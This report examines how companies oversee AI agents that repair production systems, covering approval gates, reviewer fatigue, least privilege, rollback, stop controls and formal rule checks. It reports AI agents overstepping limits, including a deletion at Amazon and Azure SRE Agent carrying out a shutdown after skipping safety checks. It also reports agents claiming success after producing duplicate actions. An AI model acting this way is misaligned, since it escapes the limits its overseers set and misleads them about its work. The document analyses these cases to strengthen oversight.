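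Amazon has since introduced mandatory peer review for production access. The Stack pointed out that the company did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. Such a review might have caught the misconfigured role, but it would not by itself ensure that a person reviewed a proposed deletion. An approval gate on destructive commands would, and it might have had little downside. If Cost Explorer was still working when the agent made its choice, waiting for approval would not have prolonged an outage, so D was close to zero and the gate would have been worthwhile even with a very reliable agent.

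The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving an AI tool. Amazon said the claim that this outage affected AWS was entirely false, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in the company.

A similar dispute followed in March 2026, after customers of Amazon's shop could not check out or see prices. Fortune (2026) reported on an e-mail in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, reportedly planned to have more senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. It said that only one of the incidents under review involved such a tool. By its account, an engineer in that incident had followed inaccurate advice that the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki, so a person was already involved between the tool's advice and the change.

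## Whether the person approving can catch a mistake

An approval gate prevents harm only if the reviewer notices when a proposal is wrong. The cost comparison for gates assumed that reviewers notice 70% of the time, but an old argument about automation suggests they may do much worse. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described industrial plants where engineers had automated the routine work and left people to watch the machinery and take over if it failed. She argued that such automation takes away the practice people need to do those jobs well.

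Experienced operators bring a process to a new level smoothly, while beginners overshoot and have to correct themselves. The skill fades without use, so someone who has spent years watching an automated plant may handle it like a beginner. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, since people most easily recall what they use often. Operators also have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal running. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone who takes over because of an alarm starts without that feel.

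Monitoring an automated system is hard because so little happens. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a quiet display for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can replace constant watching, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm breaks. At Slack in May 2020, nobody had noticed that an alarm was broken.

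Bainbridge also pointed out a contradiction in asking people to check a computer's decisions. If a company installed the computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the person checking it cannot redo the decision in time. The person can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

### What a reviewer needs

To catch a wrong repair, a reviewer needs enough time to examine it, evidence from outside the system that proposed it, the skill to judge that evidence, and the authority to reject the repair.

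Approvers can easily overlook the need for evidence that doesn't come from the monitor that raised the alert. Suppose a faulty monitor reports that 10% of the shop's payments are failing, and an agent proposes a rollback. The engineer opens the dashboard, which gets its figures from the same monitor, sees 10% and approves. This check adds no information about whether the payments are really failing. In the earlier example with 144 false triggers and 19 real ones a day, an engineer who checked only that dashboard would confirm all 163.

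The engineer could instead look at the bank's record of payments or buy something from the shop on a phone. A test purchase takes a minute or two and would expose a false report of a total outage. It would be nearly useless for checking a reported failure rate of 1.44%, since it would probably succeed whether or not the report was correct.

To have real authority to refuse a repair, an engineer needs a "Deny" button and managers who accept that some refusals will turn out to be unnecessary. Without that acceptance, approving is safer for the engineer's career. If the engineer rejects a correct repair, the outage continues and everyone can see who prolonged it, whereas an engineer who approves a wrong one merely agreed to what the system proposed.

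### Two wrong proposals among 200

If an agent makes 200 proposals a day and each takes three minutes to check, the reviewer needs ten hours a day. An engineer who can spare two hours has 36 seconds for each proposal.

If 1% of the proposals are wrong, the reviewer must find two among 198 sound ones. Someone who approves everything without reading is right 99% of the time. A careful reviewer who catches 70% of the wrong proposals, and mistakenly rejects 5% of the sound ones, gets this result:

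wrong proposals rejected per day = 2 × 0.70 = 1.4

sound proposals rejected per day = 198 × 0.05 = 9.9

share of rejections that are justified = 1.4 ÷ (1.4 + 9.9) ≈ 12%

Nearly nine out of ten refusals by this good reviewer are mistakes. Colleagues will probably complain about them, and the reviewer may learn to refuse less often.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking for more approvals can therefore make a system less safe. It compares a guard that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500, and predicts that the second reviewer will be clicking "Approve" out of habit by the 300th. The shop could ask for approval of only the 20 riskiest proposals. Reviewing them would take an hour. If both wrong proposals were among them, one in ten would be wrong, and the reviewer would have a reason to stay alert.

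But somebody has to decide which 20 are the riskiest. Reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions for the same paper agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement. A filter based on one engineer's sense of risk would let through actions that a colleague would have stopped.

### Experiments on catching errors

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when corrections took extra effort, and when they viewed AI favourably. Approval requests often have the same imbalance in effort, since a person can approve with one click but must investigate to justify a refusal.

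Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest test with AI agents. In it, 1,053 paid professional testers worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which asked permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

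A reviewer who sees two wrong proposals a day and catches 13.6% of them would catch one roughly every four days. At a 5% catch rate, it would be one every ten days. In the earlier example of a full outage with a fairly unreliable agent, requiring approval is worth the wait only if reviewers catch at least half of the wrong actions, so it would no longer be justified. In the slow failure, where 1.44% of payments fail, the break-even catch rate is 3.6%, so even tired reviewers would catch just enough to justify the delay.

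An automated check, which uses a model to judge each command, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers stopped only six that the check allowed, so adding their approval to the check would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic was arguing that its customers should switch to this check. The testers also had less to lose than an on-call engineer, because they worked in a test environment and not on their own code.

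Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which the automated check missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. In those misses, it usually identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. A careful engineer who knows what they asked for could catch that kind of mistake.

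Errors are hard to find even when they are common. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 people six programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect in two. Although the researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functions, participants fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). In 79% of the tasks where they missed a hidden defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

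Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though part of the difference may be the time it took to fix the code. Beginners resolved 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so a company that picks reviewers for that experience may be choosing on the wrong basis.

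A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants resolved 50% of hidden defects (12 of 24) that came straight after a task that failed its checks, but 9% (1 of 11) when there was one correct task in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is very imprecise. The drop is still worrying because an on-call engineer may see a hundred sound proposals between two wrong ones.

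### From approving to interrupting

Data from ordinary use fits the experiments. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic, but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Most of the commands are presumably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users approve without looking. A plan also gives people more to disagree with, including matters of taste, so the gap between the two rates doesn't measure attention alone.

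By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written rules to let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a real preference. This possibility is the weakness in Microsoft's advice to automate whatever a team always approves.

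Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) finds that people supervise Claude differently as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions that share is over 40%. Over a similar span, the share of turns in which users interrupt Claude rises from 5% to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

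That is plausible, but an interruption doesn't show that someone caught a mistake. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing context or a correction (32%), while 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who gave up earlier.

Interrupting an automated system works better in programming than in repairs to a live service, because a programmer can usually discard bad code before anyone runs it. A typical Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds, which would leave little time to stop a restart.

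### What a good approval request contains

*From recommendation to remediation in 4 stages*, by the software company Elastic, requires five things of an approval request. The table applies them to the shop's faulty checkout.

| Part | In the shop's request | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Failures by card brand and by checkout version | The engineer relies on the agent's confidence |
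| Action | Restore the previous version on one named server | The engineer authorises more than intended |
| Decider | The name of the engineer who answers | Nobody is accountable for the decision |
| Deadline | 15 minutes, after which the request lapses | The repair runs on outdated evidence |
| Outcome | What ran, and the failure rate afterwards | Nobody learns whether the repair worked |

The approval request should start with the decision, then give the evidence, the target, the expected effect and blast radius, and what happens if the engineer refuses or doesn't answer. Elastic wants the form to need only a yes or no and optional notes. If the engineer has to type the name of a server, the proposal wasn't specific enough.

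Elastic's worked example shows how hard it is to follow such a design. An agent proposes clearing outdated prices stored on one checkout server. The evidence is a count of matching error messages and the agent's own analysis, so the engineer still has no independent source. After the repair, the system counts the same error messages again, but they would also disappear if the server had stopped handling orders altogether. A sample chat message also puts the reviewer's notes after "Approved by" instead of a name.

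Elastic says its gate gives reviewers enough evidence to decide "in seconds", but it reports no test of whether they decide correctly. Dissanayake's participants needed minutes to find hidden defects, and a form that encourages quick answers could make reviewers worse at finding them.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better display helps people catch an agent's mistakes. Twelve employees of a large technology firm judged an agent's answers to research questions, and half of the answers were wrong. For some answers, participants saw the agent's steps and screenshots. For others, they also saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence and a mark showing whether the agent had met each requirement.

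Participants' accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1% with the new display, or from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The two extra correct judgements were sound answers that participants no longer rejected. When participants did catch an error, they took about 230 seconds with the new display, down from 271. But when they missed one, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6.

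The researchers suspect that green check marks contributed to this false confidence, because the display also showed them for requirements the agent had wrongly judged to be met. With only 12 participants, the study can't rule out a modest benefit, but it suggests that a clearer account of the agent's reasoning mainly saves time. To catch more mistakes, the shop would probably do better to include in the request a figure from outside the agent's telemetry, such as the bank's count of completed payments.

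### Who should respond first

A much bigger change would be to stop calling people for most incidents. *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (Tane, 2026) argues that companies set alarm thresholds high because waking an engineer is expensive. It says agents can investigate far more warnings at little cost, so companies should have them respond first, fix what they can, and page a person only for problems they haven't seen before, with the evidence already assembled. Tane is building a company on this idea.

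The proposal would address the load problem. If agents handled 190 of the 200 daily cases, an engineer could spend an hour on each of the other ten in the time that three-minute reviews of all 200 would have taken. A small example is Anthropic's engineer who asked Claude about 44 missing tests at 10 p.m. Anthropic says such a message used to lead to about an hour of investigation and repair.

Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, replied a day later in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026). Hochstein expects agents to fix many incidents, but worries about a complex failure that an agent tries to repair and makes worse before anyone joins in. Engineers would then have to understand the original fault, the agent's changes and how they interact, perhaps while the agent keeps making changes. Hochstein adds that better models may be harder to predict, because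 people are used to reasoning about how colleagues behave, and agents pursue their goals differently.

The disagreement depends largely on whether an agent can tell that a problem is new to it. The evidence so far favours Hochstein, since Claude repeatedly mistook a lost cache for a familiar shortage of capacity. An agent that makes this kind of mistake has no reason to page anybody. It may also try several repairs, as Stratus did after wrong diagnoses, and leave them for an engineer who joins late.

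Tane suggests a trial in which an agent investigates a team's noisiest alarm for two weeks, while engineers count how often they reach a conclusion the agent missed. This is a sensible, low-effort way to test routine work. It would reveal little about Hochstein's scenario, because most alerts from a noisy alarm are false and a disastrous failure is unlikely to occur in that time. The trial is also safer than the proposal, since the agent only reads data and posts its findings.

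A compromise would be to let the agent respond first but page a person after one failed repair, regardless of the agent's confidence in its diagnosis. This would sometimes wake an engineer unnecessarily, but the engineer would have to sort out at most one of the agent's changes.

### Governing policies instead of cases

Google wants to move people further from individual decisions. It says reviewing AI-written code line by line leads to fatigue and rubber-stamping as the volume grows, so engineers should review designs, intentions and policies instead. In operations, Google wants engineers to set limits on what agents can do and check the data used to test them. It says it is "counterproductive" to artificially preserve manual intervention skills that don't scale.

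The experiments support Google on rubber-stamping but are less clear on whether people make better decisions when they write rules. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised a simulated assistant. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as reading bank transactions while arranging a trip. People who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of those seven, while people who set rules in advance for four kinds of action blocked about 40%.

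The rule-writers could allow each kind of action, forbid it or require the system to ask. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later, without random assignment, which weakens the comparison. Professional engineers might also write firmer rules. Even so, a policy that refers most decisions to a person does not reduce the problem of tired reviewers.

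Firm rules have a different gap, because they can't cover failures that nobody foresaw. During the October 2025 outage, AWS's engineers had no established procedure for the collapse of the lease system, and they later had to override their own health checks. Google also relies on engineers when AI Operator can't find a cause or reaches its limits.

If the agents succeed, those engineers get less practice. In a team of eight that handles 40 incidents a month, each engineer gets five. If agents resolve 95% of them, only two a month remain, which will tend to be the hardest, and each engineer gets one every four months. Google is probably right that nobody needs to practise restarting servers by hand, but its own design still depends on engineers who are skilled at diagnosing unfamiliar failures.

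Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely step in. She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. The shop could similarly have engineers diagnose four slow incidents a month before they see the agent's answer. If each incident lasted fifteen minutes longer as a result, at a burn rate of 14.4, the practice would use 2% of the month's error budget. The shop would also learn how often the engineers and the agent disagree.

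Routine incidents won't prepare anyone for a failure like the one at AWS. Bainbridge recommended simulators for rare events, but warned that they cannot reproduce faults nobody has thought of, so the training should teach general strategies for solving problems. Few companies seem to have started this kind of training. In *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan*, Faye (2026) reports on a survey of 25 technology and security leaders, 19 of whom had agents in production. None of the 19 let agents take high-risk actions without a person, but only four of the 25 had rehearsed an incident involving AI.

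## Limits, rollback and stop controls

Because reviewers miss many wrong proposals, companies also set limits that apply even when nobody is paying attention. Google enforces many of its limits in Actus, the system that carries out the changes its AI agents request.

The online shop could handle a capacity change in the same way. Suppose its ten checkout servers are at 90% load, and an agent plans to lower this to 60% by taking five servers from the group that prepares sales reports. That group has 20 servers at 60% load.

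The agent submits a request by choosing from a list of permitted tools, such as tools for adding capacity or moving traffic. It cannot run its own scripts. Actus fills in the missing details and turns the request into an exact plan, which in this case would name the five servers.

Actus then confirms that the request relates to an open incident and carries out a dry run, in which the tool works out the effects of a change without making it. The dry run would show the load on the reporting servers rising from 60% to 80%. Actus also checks for spare capacity and for other changes in progress. If an engineer is about to take three reporting servers out for maintenance, either change is safe alone, but together they would leave 12 servers with no room to spare:

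load on the remaining reporting servers = 20 × 60 ÷ 12 = 100%

If the risk score is high, Actus sends the change to an engineer for approval. Otherwise it moves the servers and monitors the move until it succeeds or fails. A successful move only gives the checkout five more servers, so the agent still has to check whether customers can pay.

Google separates Actus from the AI model so that the limits stay the same even when the models change quickly. Actus applies fixed checks, whereas a model may follow an instruction once and ignore it the next time. Azure SRE Agent once went ahead with a shutdown after only three of the five safety checks in its instructions. A separate layer could have blocked the shutdown until all five had passed. Brooker (2026) describes the same idea for cloud agents, where the agent runs inside a closed box and can reach outside it only through a gateway.

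Dividing an agent into parts with different permissions need not make it less capable. Yang and colleagues divided theirs into a planner that cannot run commands, a part that can only read, and a part that can make changes using only approved commands. The agent solved far more AIOpsLab tasks than the previous best agent. They credit the separation, but they also changed how the agent handles memory and long outputs, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped.

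None of these checks tests whether the diagnosis is correct. If the checkout is overloaded because it lost its cache, moving five servers could pass every check without fixing the fault.

### What each limit stops

In Google's example, an agent with an engineer's standing access could bring down the company's worldwide service after a single bad prompt. Google therefore gives each agent its own identity and grants it only the access a task needs, a practice known as least privilege. Microsoft lets customers give Azure SRE Agent access to a single resource, a group of resources or a whole subscription, but recommends subscription-wide access only for development and testing. If the shop keeps its checkout and customer database in one group, an agent with general write access to that group can change both.

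Azure SRE Agent blocks deletions and access to stored secrets. It also checks for a lock before changing a resource, and it cannot modify one that an administrator has locked as read-only. It checks that a subscription's identifier has the right format, which catches a garbled identifier but not a valid one for the wrong subscription. A ban on deletion also doesn't block every harmful action, since stopping a checkout service deletes nothing but still prevents customers from paying.

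Caps limit how much an agent can do in a given time. Microsoft's network system has one cap on how often an agent acts and another on how many devices its actions affect at once. A company needs both, because if an agent may restart one server a minute and each restart takes ten minutes, ten servers can be down at the same time without the agent exceeding the cap on how often it acts.

Reviewers who approve changes separately can miss the combined effect of several small ones. A cap on the running total addresses this. HKU SPACE's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes AWS rules that depend on an agent's earlier actions. These rules can limit total spending in a session, require steps to happen in a certain order, and tighten the agent's permissions when no person is involved.

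Microsoft's network system calculates an action's blast radius from a map of which services and customers rely on each device. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* reports that no action exceeded its predicted blast radius, but a prediction can be too low if the map is incomplete. If the shop's map links a database to checkout and order tracking but leaves out the login service, which also relies on it, the system will predict that a restart affects two services when it affects three. Engineers who use the same map to check the outcome could also miss the login service.

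A circuit breaker halts or restricts the automation after too many actions or failures. Microsoft's breakers react to failed repairs, so they work only if the system detects the failure. Suppose an agent keeps shutting down servers that report errors, and each alert clears because the server has stopped reporting. The system would count every shutdown as a success. A breaker set to trip after three shutdowns in ten minutes would still halt the agent.

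The table shows how each limit behaves if the telemetry is wrong.

| Limit | What it stops | With wrong telemetry |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity and least privilege | Changes outside the agent's assigned services | Still works |
| Blocked commands and locks | Deletions, access to secrets, changes to locked resources | Still works |
| Caps on the rate and number of actions | Many changes in a short time | Still works |
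| Cap on the share of servers removed | Loss of most of a service's capacity | Works if the server count is right |
| Spare-capacity check | Overload of the remaining servers | May allow a harmful change |
| Blast-radius calculation | Changes that affect too many customers | Works if the map and the data on spare equipment are right |
| Circuit breaker on failed repairs | Repeated use of a repair that doesn't work | May not trip |

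The limits that still work are crude, and they can block a good repair. The cap AWS announced for its load balancers after the October 2025 outage could do this. But a crude limit might have helped Google in December 2020, when its automation cut the login service's storage allowance after a false reading of zero. A cap of 10% a day on such cuts would have limited the first cut whatever the reading was, and given engineers more time to notice the mistake.

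Microsoft's network system also requires several independent runs of a model to agree before a critical decision goes ahead. This can filter out the model's random mistakes, but it offers little protection against a faulty monitor, because every run may use the same false reading.

### What a rollback cannot restore

Microsoft's network system saves a device's settings before it changes them. If the device then fails its checks, or if health readings get worse, the system restores the old settings without asking anyone. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* says the system rolled back a small percentage of repairs, always within the time limit, but doesn't give the percentage. Because the rollback also relies on telemetry, a monitor that breaks just after a good repair could cause the system to undo it.

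*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes between an agent's own notes, which a company can always discard, and the changes the agent has made in the world. It counts a change as irreversible if nothing can make up for it or if the remedy would cost too much. By this definition, the same change can be reversible for one company and irreversible for another that can't afford the remedy.

Deleted data can be restored only up to the last copy. If the shop copied its order database at 2:00 and an agent deletes the database at 2:40, the restored database will lack forty minutes of paid orders. *Parallax* (2026) proposes that the system save a copy immediately before any destructive action, which would close most of that gap. It acknowledges that a copy does not help with e-mails or requests to other companies' services, and recommends human approval for irreversible outside actions.

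An agent that sends a wrong message can only compensate for it. If it tells 4,000 customers that it has cancelled their orders, it can send a correction, but some of them will already have bought elsewhere. Database engineers have long used sagas, in which each step of a long job is paired with one that compensates for it, such as a refund for a charge. If a later step fails, the software runs the compensating steps in reverse order. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, found that the ability to undo outside effects such as payments and deletions was especially rare.

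When a rollback would also remove later fixes, Google can either switch off the faulty feature or have AI write and release a small patch. The patch keeps those fixes, but it adds new code to a service that is already malfunctioning, whereas a rollback returns the service to a version that engineers have seen running.

### Tests of systems that check or undo repairs

An agent that can undo its own mistakes can try more than one repair. *POLAR* (2026) explains that Stratus, one of the agents tested in SREGym, groups its actions into short transactions and saves the system's state before each one. A separate undo agent keeps a list of the actions. At the end of a transaction, Stratus uses a score for the severity of the failure to decide whether to keep the changes or have the undo agent reverse them.

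For instance, if the score starts at 10 and a repair lowers it to 7, Stratus keeps the repair. If the next repair raises it to 12, Stratus returns to the state that scored 7. Stratus decides at the end of a transaction, so a restart that makes things worse for a few seconds doesn't necessarily cause it to undo the repair.

*STRATUS* (Chen et al., 2025) reports that its agent solved at least 1.5 times as many repair problems as earlier agents on AIOpsLab and ITBench, with several models. The failures in these benchmarks are staged, and the method is only as reliable as its score. If the score counted active alerts, for example, switching off a broken program could look like an improvement. *POLAR* also criticises Stratus for not setting out in advance the steps for undoing a repair, so people can examine them only afterwards.

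Another approach is to test the whole plan before any of it runs. Tan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Adaptive Cloud Healing*, had a language model assemble plans from basic repairs, such as restarting a service, adding capacity or rerouting traffic. A simulator trained on past failures then predicted how each step would change the system's health. The plan's score falls as the predicted risk and the remaining severity rise:

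plan score = −(weight 1 × risk + weight 2 × remaining severity)

The system runs a plan only if its score is above a set threshold. Otherwise it tries again with a different prompt or records the case for later analysis.

In tests on faults deliberately caused in OpenStack, open-source software for running clouds, the system's safety score was 0.89 with the check and 0.58 when it ran plans unchecked. Recovery took about 72 seconds with the check and 77 without it, so checking did not slow repairs. The paper's results don't support its summary's claim that the system cut average recovery time by over 40%. The cut was 15% against the fastest rival, which took 85 seconds, and 37% against the slowest, which took 115.

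The simulator is weakest on very rare faults, where the shop would need it most. Tan and colleagues warn that the system may still produce risky plans for these faults because it has encountered few of them. When they introduced a type of fault it had never encountered, only 40% of its repairs worked at first, and it needed about 15 attempts to get above 80%. A company can run 15 attempts in a test environment, but its customers wouldn't tolerate that many during a real outage.

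The 2026 review *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* lists rollback among several ways to make applications built on AI agents more reliable. It notes that the evidence for these methods comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

### What a mathematical proof covers

AWS released a preview of Greenlight, its product for holding agents to fixed rules, on 1 December 2026. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) reports that an agent can't use any tool or reach any network destination until the customer allows it. A language model drafts rules from the customer's procedures, security standards and records of what agents have done. Greenlight then looks for rules that contradict each other and shows the customer's team which past actions a new rule would have blocked. Once the team approves the rules, Greenlight checks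 every tool call against them outside the agent, so the agent can't change or bypass them.

Greenlight uses automated reasoning, which applies mathematical logic to the rules instead of testing cases one by one. In *A ‘Doctor Strange’ moment for AI?* (Lichtenberg, 2026), AWS vice president Shawn Bice explained a proof as the absence of a counterexample. The software searches for any permitted series of actions that breaks the rule. If there is none, the rule always holds within the model.

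Suppose a shop wants at least eight checkout servers in service at all times, and its agent can add or remove one server at a time. If the agent may remove a server whenever eight or more are in service, there is a counterexample, because one removal from eight leaves seven. If the agent may remove a server only when at least nine are in service, there is no counterexample, so the minimum holds for any series of additions and removals, including series too long to test.

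The proof covers only what the shop has described. If two agents both detect nine servers and each removes one at the same time, seven remain. A proof that assumes a single agent does not cover this case, and according to Help Net Security, AWS has yet to add support for systems with several agents. The shop also needs a correct count. If two of the nine servers have failed but the monitor counts them as working, the agent can remove a working one and leave only six. Eight servers may also be too few during a sale, but the agent will still follow the rule it was given.

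In Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, Bice accepts that a proof applies only to the rules and the system that the customer has specified, and says that Greenlight is one tool among several. AWS similarly warns in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) that the quality of a related product's results depends on how well the customer defines the policy. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, reports AWS's claim that a policy that holds in one scenario will hold in any. This would be a poor reason to trust an agent, since the case for a proof is that it covers every modelled scenario from the start.

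Matt Garman, the AWS chief executive, used a calculation to argue for the product. According to ITWeb, Garman said that an error rate of 0.1% over 1,000 steps leaves about a 35% success rate. The correct figure is slightly higher:

chance of no error in 1,000 steps = 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

This is the chance that the agent makes no mistakes, assuming mistakes are independent. The agent may still succeed if it notices and corrects a mistake. Most repairs also need far fewer steps. At the same error rate, an agent would complete a 50-step repair without a mistake about 95% of the time.

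Greenlight would stop only the mistakes that break a rule. If half of all mistakes did, the error rate would fall to 0.05%, and the chance of 1,000 steps without an error would rise to about 61%. The agent could still restart the wrong server, for example, if the rules allowed it to restart any server.

### Stopping and restarting the agents

Google's engineers can use what the company calls a "Red Button" to pause every agent action in progress, block new actions, or withdraw the agents' permission to act without approval across all of Google's systems. Withdrawing permission is the mildest option because the agents can still investigate and propose repairs, so engineers keep that help during a large outage.

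A pause can leave a change half finished. In the shop's capacity change, an engineer might press the button when all five servers have left the reporting group but only two are serving the checkout. The other three would sit idle while both groups were short of capacity. The execution layer therefore has to record each completed step so that an engineer can finish the move or reverse it.

MarketBeat reports that Delta Air Lines' gateway can automatically block traffic to an agent within seconds if the agent's evaluation scores cross a threshold, though Delta's agents still work under human supervision. Those seconds start when the score crosses the threshold, and the agent may have made its first mistake well before then. If an agent acted every five seconds and was scored every ten minutes, it could take 120 actions between scores. Blocking new requests to an agent also doesn't necessarily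 stop an action already under way.

The stop control has to work during the outage. Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?* points out that a company may depend on one login service for the agent, the override and the backup application. If that service fails, staff lose access to all three, but an agent that is already logged in might keep running. The shop could test for this by blocking its login service in a drill and trying to stop the agent.

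Before restarting the agents, engineers need to clear requests and approvals from before the stop, because conditions have probably changed. They can then return permissions gradually. The shop might first let the agent restart single servers with approval, and allow it to move capacity only after those restarts have worked. Tasks that were in progress need the most care, since some may have finished without the agent detecting it.

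### Retries that repeat an order or a payment

Microsoft 365, an e-mail and office service, had an outage of about 24 hours on 12 and 13 November 2026. A hidden software fault surfaced when network traffic changed and the gateways had less capacity than usual. Microsoft said neither a cyberattack nor an AI agent was involved. The city council of Hamilton, New Zealand, kept its online payments and applications closed over the weekend, even as Microsoft restored service, and reopened them one at a time after checks.

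Eurasia Review uses the outage to discuss what an AI agent would do in the first minutes after a service returns. In its hypothetical example, a hospital's agent orders medical supplies just before the connection drops. The supplier accepts the order, but the confirmation never reaches the agent. If the agent resends the order, the hospital gets two deliveries, but if it never resends unconfirmed orders, the hospital will sometimes go without supplies it needs.

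Software that redirects work after a service-level breach can cause the same problem without any outage. Suppose the shop promises refunds within an hour, and one has been waiting for 70 minutes. The system passes the request to a second program, which sends the money. But the first program had already sent the refund and lost its connection before recording the payment. The customer gets two refunds, and the dashboard shows that the delay is over. In *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks*, Erman, Francini and Papadis (2026) warn that repeated actions of this kind can leave a service looking healthy while it behaves wrongly.

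The usual protection is an idempotency key, a unique label for one intended action. The agent attaches the same key each time it sends the request. The receiving service stores the key, and if it receives the key again, it returns the original result without repeating the action.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how well agents avoid duplicate actions. In 25,930 runs with nine models, the agents sent e-mails, charged customers and released software in a simulated company while Li made some of the requests fail. The best models almost always checked whether an action had happened before they repeated it. They produced duplicates in 0.5% of runs when the check could show whether the action had happened, but in 56% when the first request was slow and arrived after the check.

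Li proved that careful checking cannot solve this by itself. If the first request never arrives, the agent has to send another to complete the task. A delayed request gives the same empty lookup result as a lost one until it arrives, so the agent will send another then too. Waiting helps only if there is a known limit on the delay. In one set of tests, requests arrived up to two hours late, and waiting an hour worked less well than using keys.

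When every service accepted keys, agents used them in 98% of runs, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates occurred when the agent left the key off the first request or changed it on the retry. People can't rely on agents to report duplicates, because in 90% of the runs that produced one, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

How a company builds the key therefore matters. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates it from the agent's name, the type of action, its contents and the time period. If each period lasts an hour, a retry after a 24-hour outage gets a new key, and the receiving service treats it as a new order. Two separate orders with the same contents could also get the same key if they are placed in the same hour. It would be safer for the shop to give each order a number before the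 first attempt and use that number as the key. The receiving service must also remember keys for longer than an outage is likely to last.

Restoring an agent to an earlier saved state can defeat these precautions, because the agent may lose its record of what it did after that state was saved. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a security analysis of five agent frameworks in which such a restoration led to a double payment. One remedy is to record completed external actions where the restoration will not erase them. Another is to queue outgoing requests and release them only after software has checked the whole series.

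Some services don't accept keys, so the company has to compare its own records with the other party's, which is called reconciliation. Say the shop sent its supplier 1,000 orders before the connection failed and received 940 confirmations. The supplier's records show 45 of the other 60. If the agent had resent all 60, the supplier would have shipped 45 orders twice, and if the agent had dropped them all, 15 customers would have received nothing. The agent now needs to resend only the 15 missing orders, once staff have confirmed with the supplier that none of them is still on its way.

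The agent also has to check that it still has permission to spend the money, since a manager may have cancelled the purchase or an employee may have placed the order by phone. Eurasia Review suggests a test for companies to run before buying an agent. The vendor simulates a supplier that accepts an order but sends no confirmation. An employee then confirms the order by another route, and after that the agent's connection comes back. The agent passes if exactly one order goes through and the next shift can work out what happened.

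## What the audit trail records and what it cannot show

If nobody approved a repair beforehand, checking the record afterwards may be the company's only chance to find a mistake. Suppose server 7, one of the shop's ten checkout servers, starts failing payments at 2:09 a.m. and an agent restarts it. The table compares a complete record of that restart with the closest fields Microsoft documents for Azure SRE Agent.

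| Part of the record | The shop's entry | Closest field for Azure SRE Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw signal | From 2:09:00 to 2:14:00, server 7 failed 612 of 1,020 payments; the other nine failed 2 of 9,180 | Incident title and severity; query results in the tool output |
| Age of the signal | 20 seconds at the decision, 65 seconds when the command ran | None for the readings, only for the incident |
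| Rule or model version | Model name and version; version 41 of the agent's instructions | Model name and response plan |
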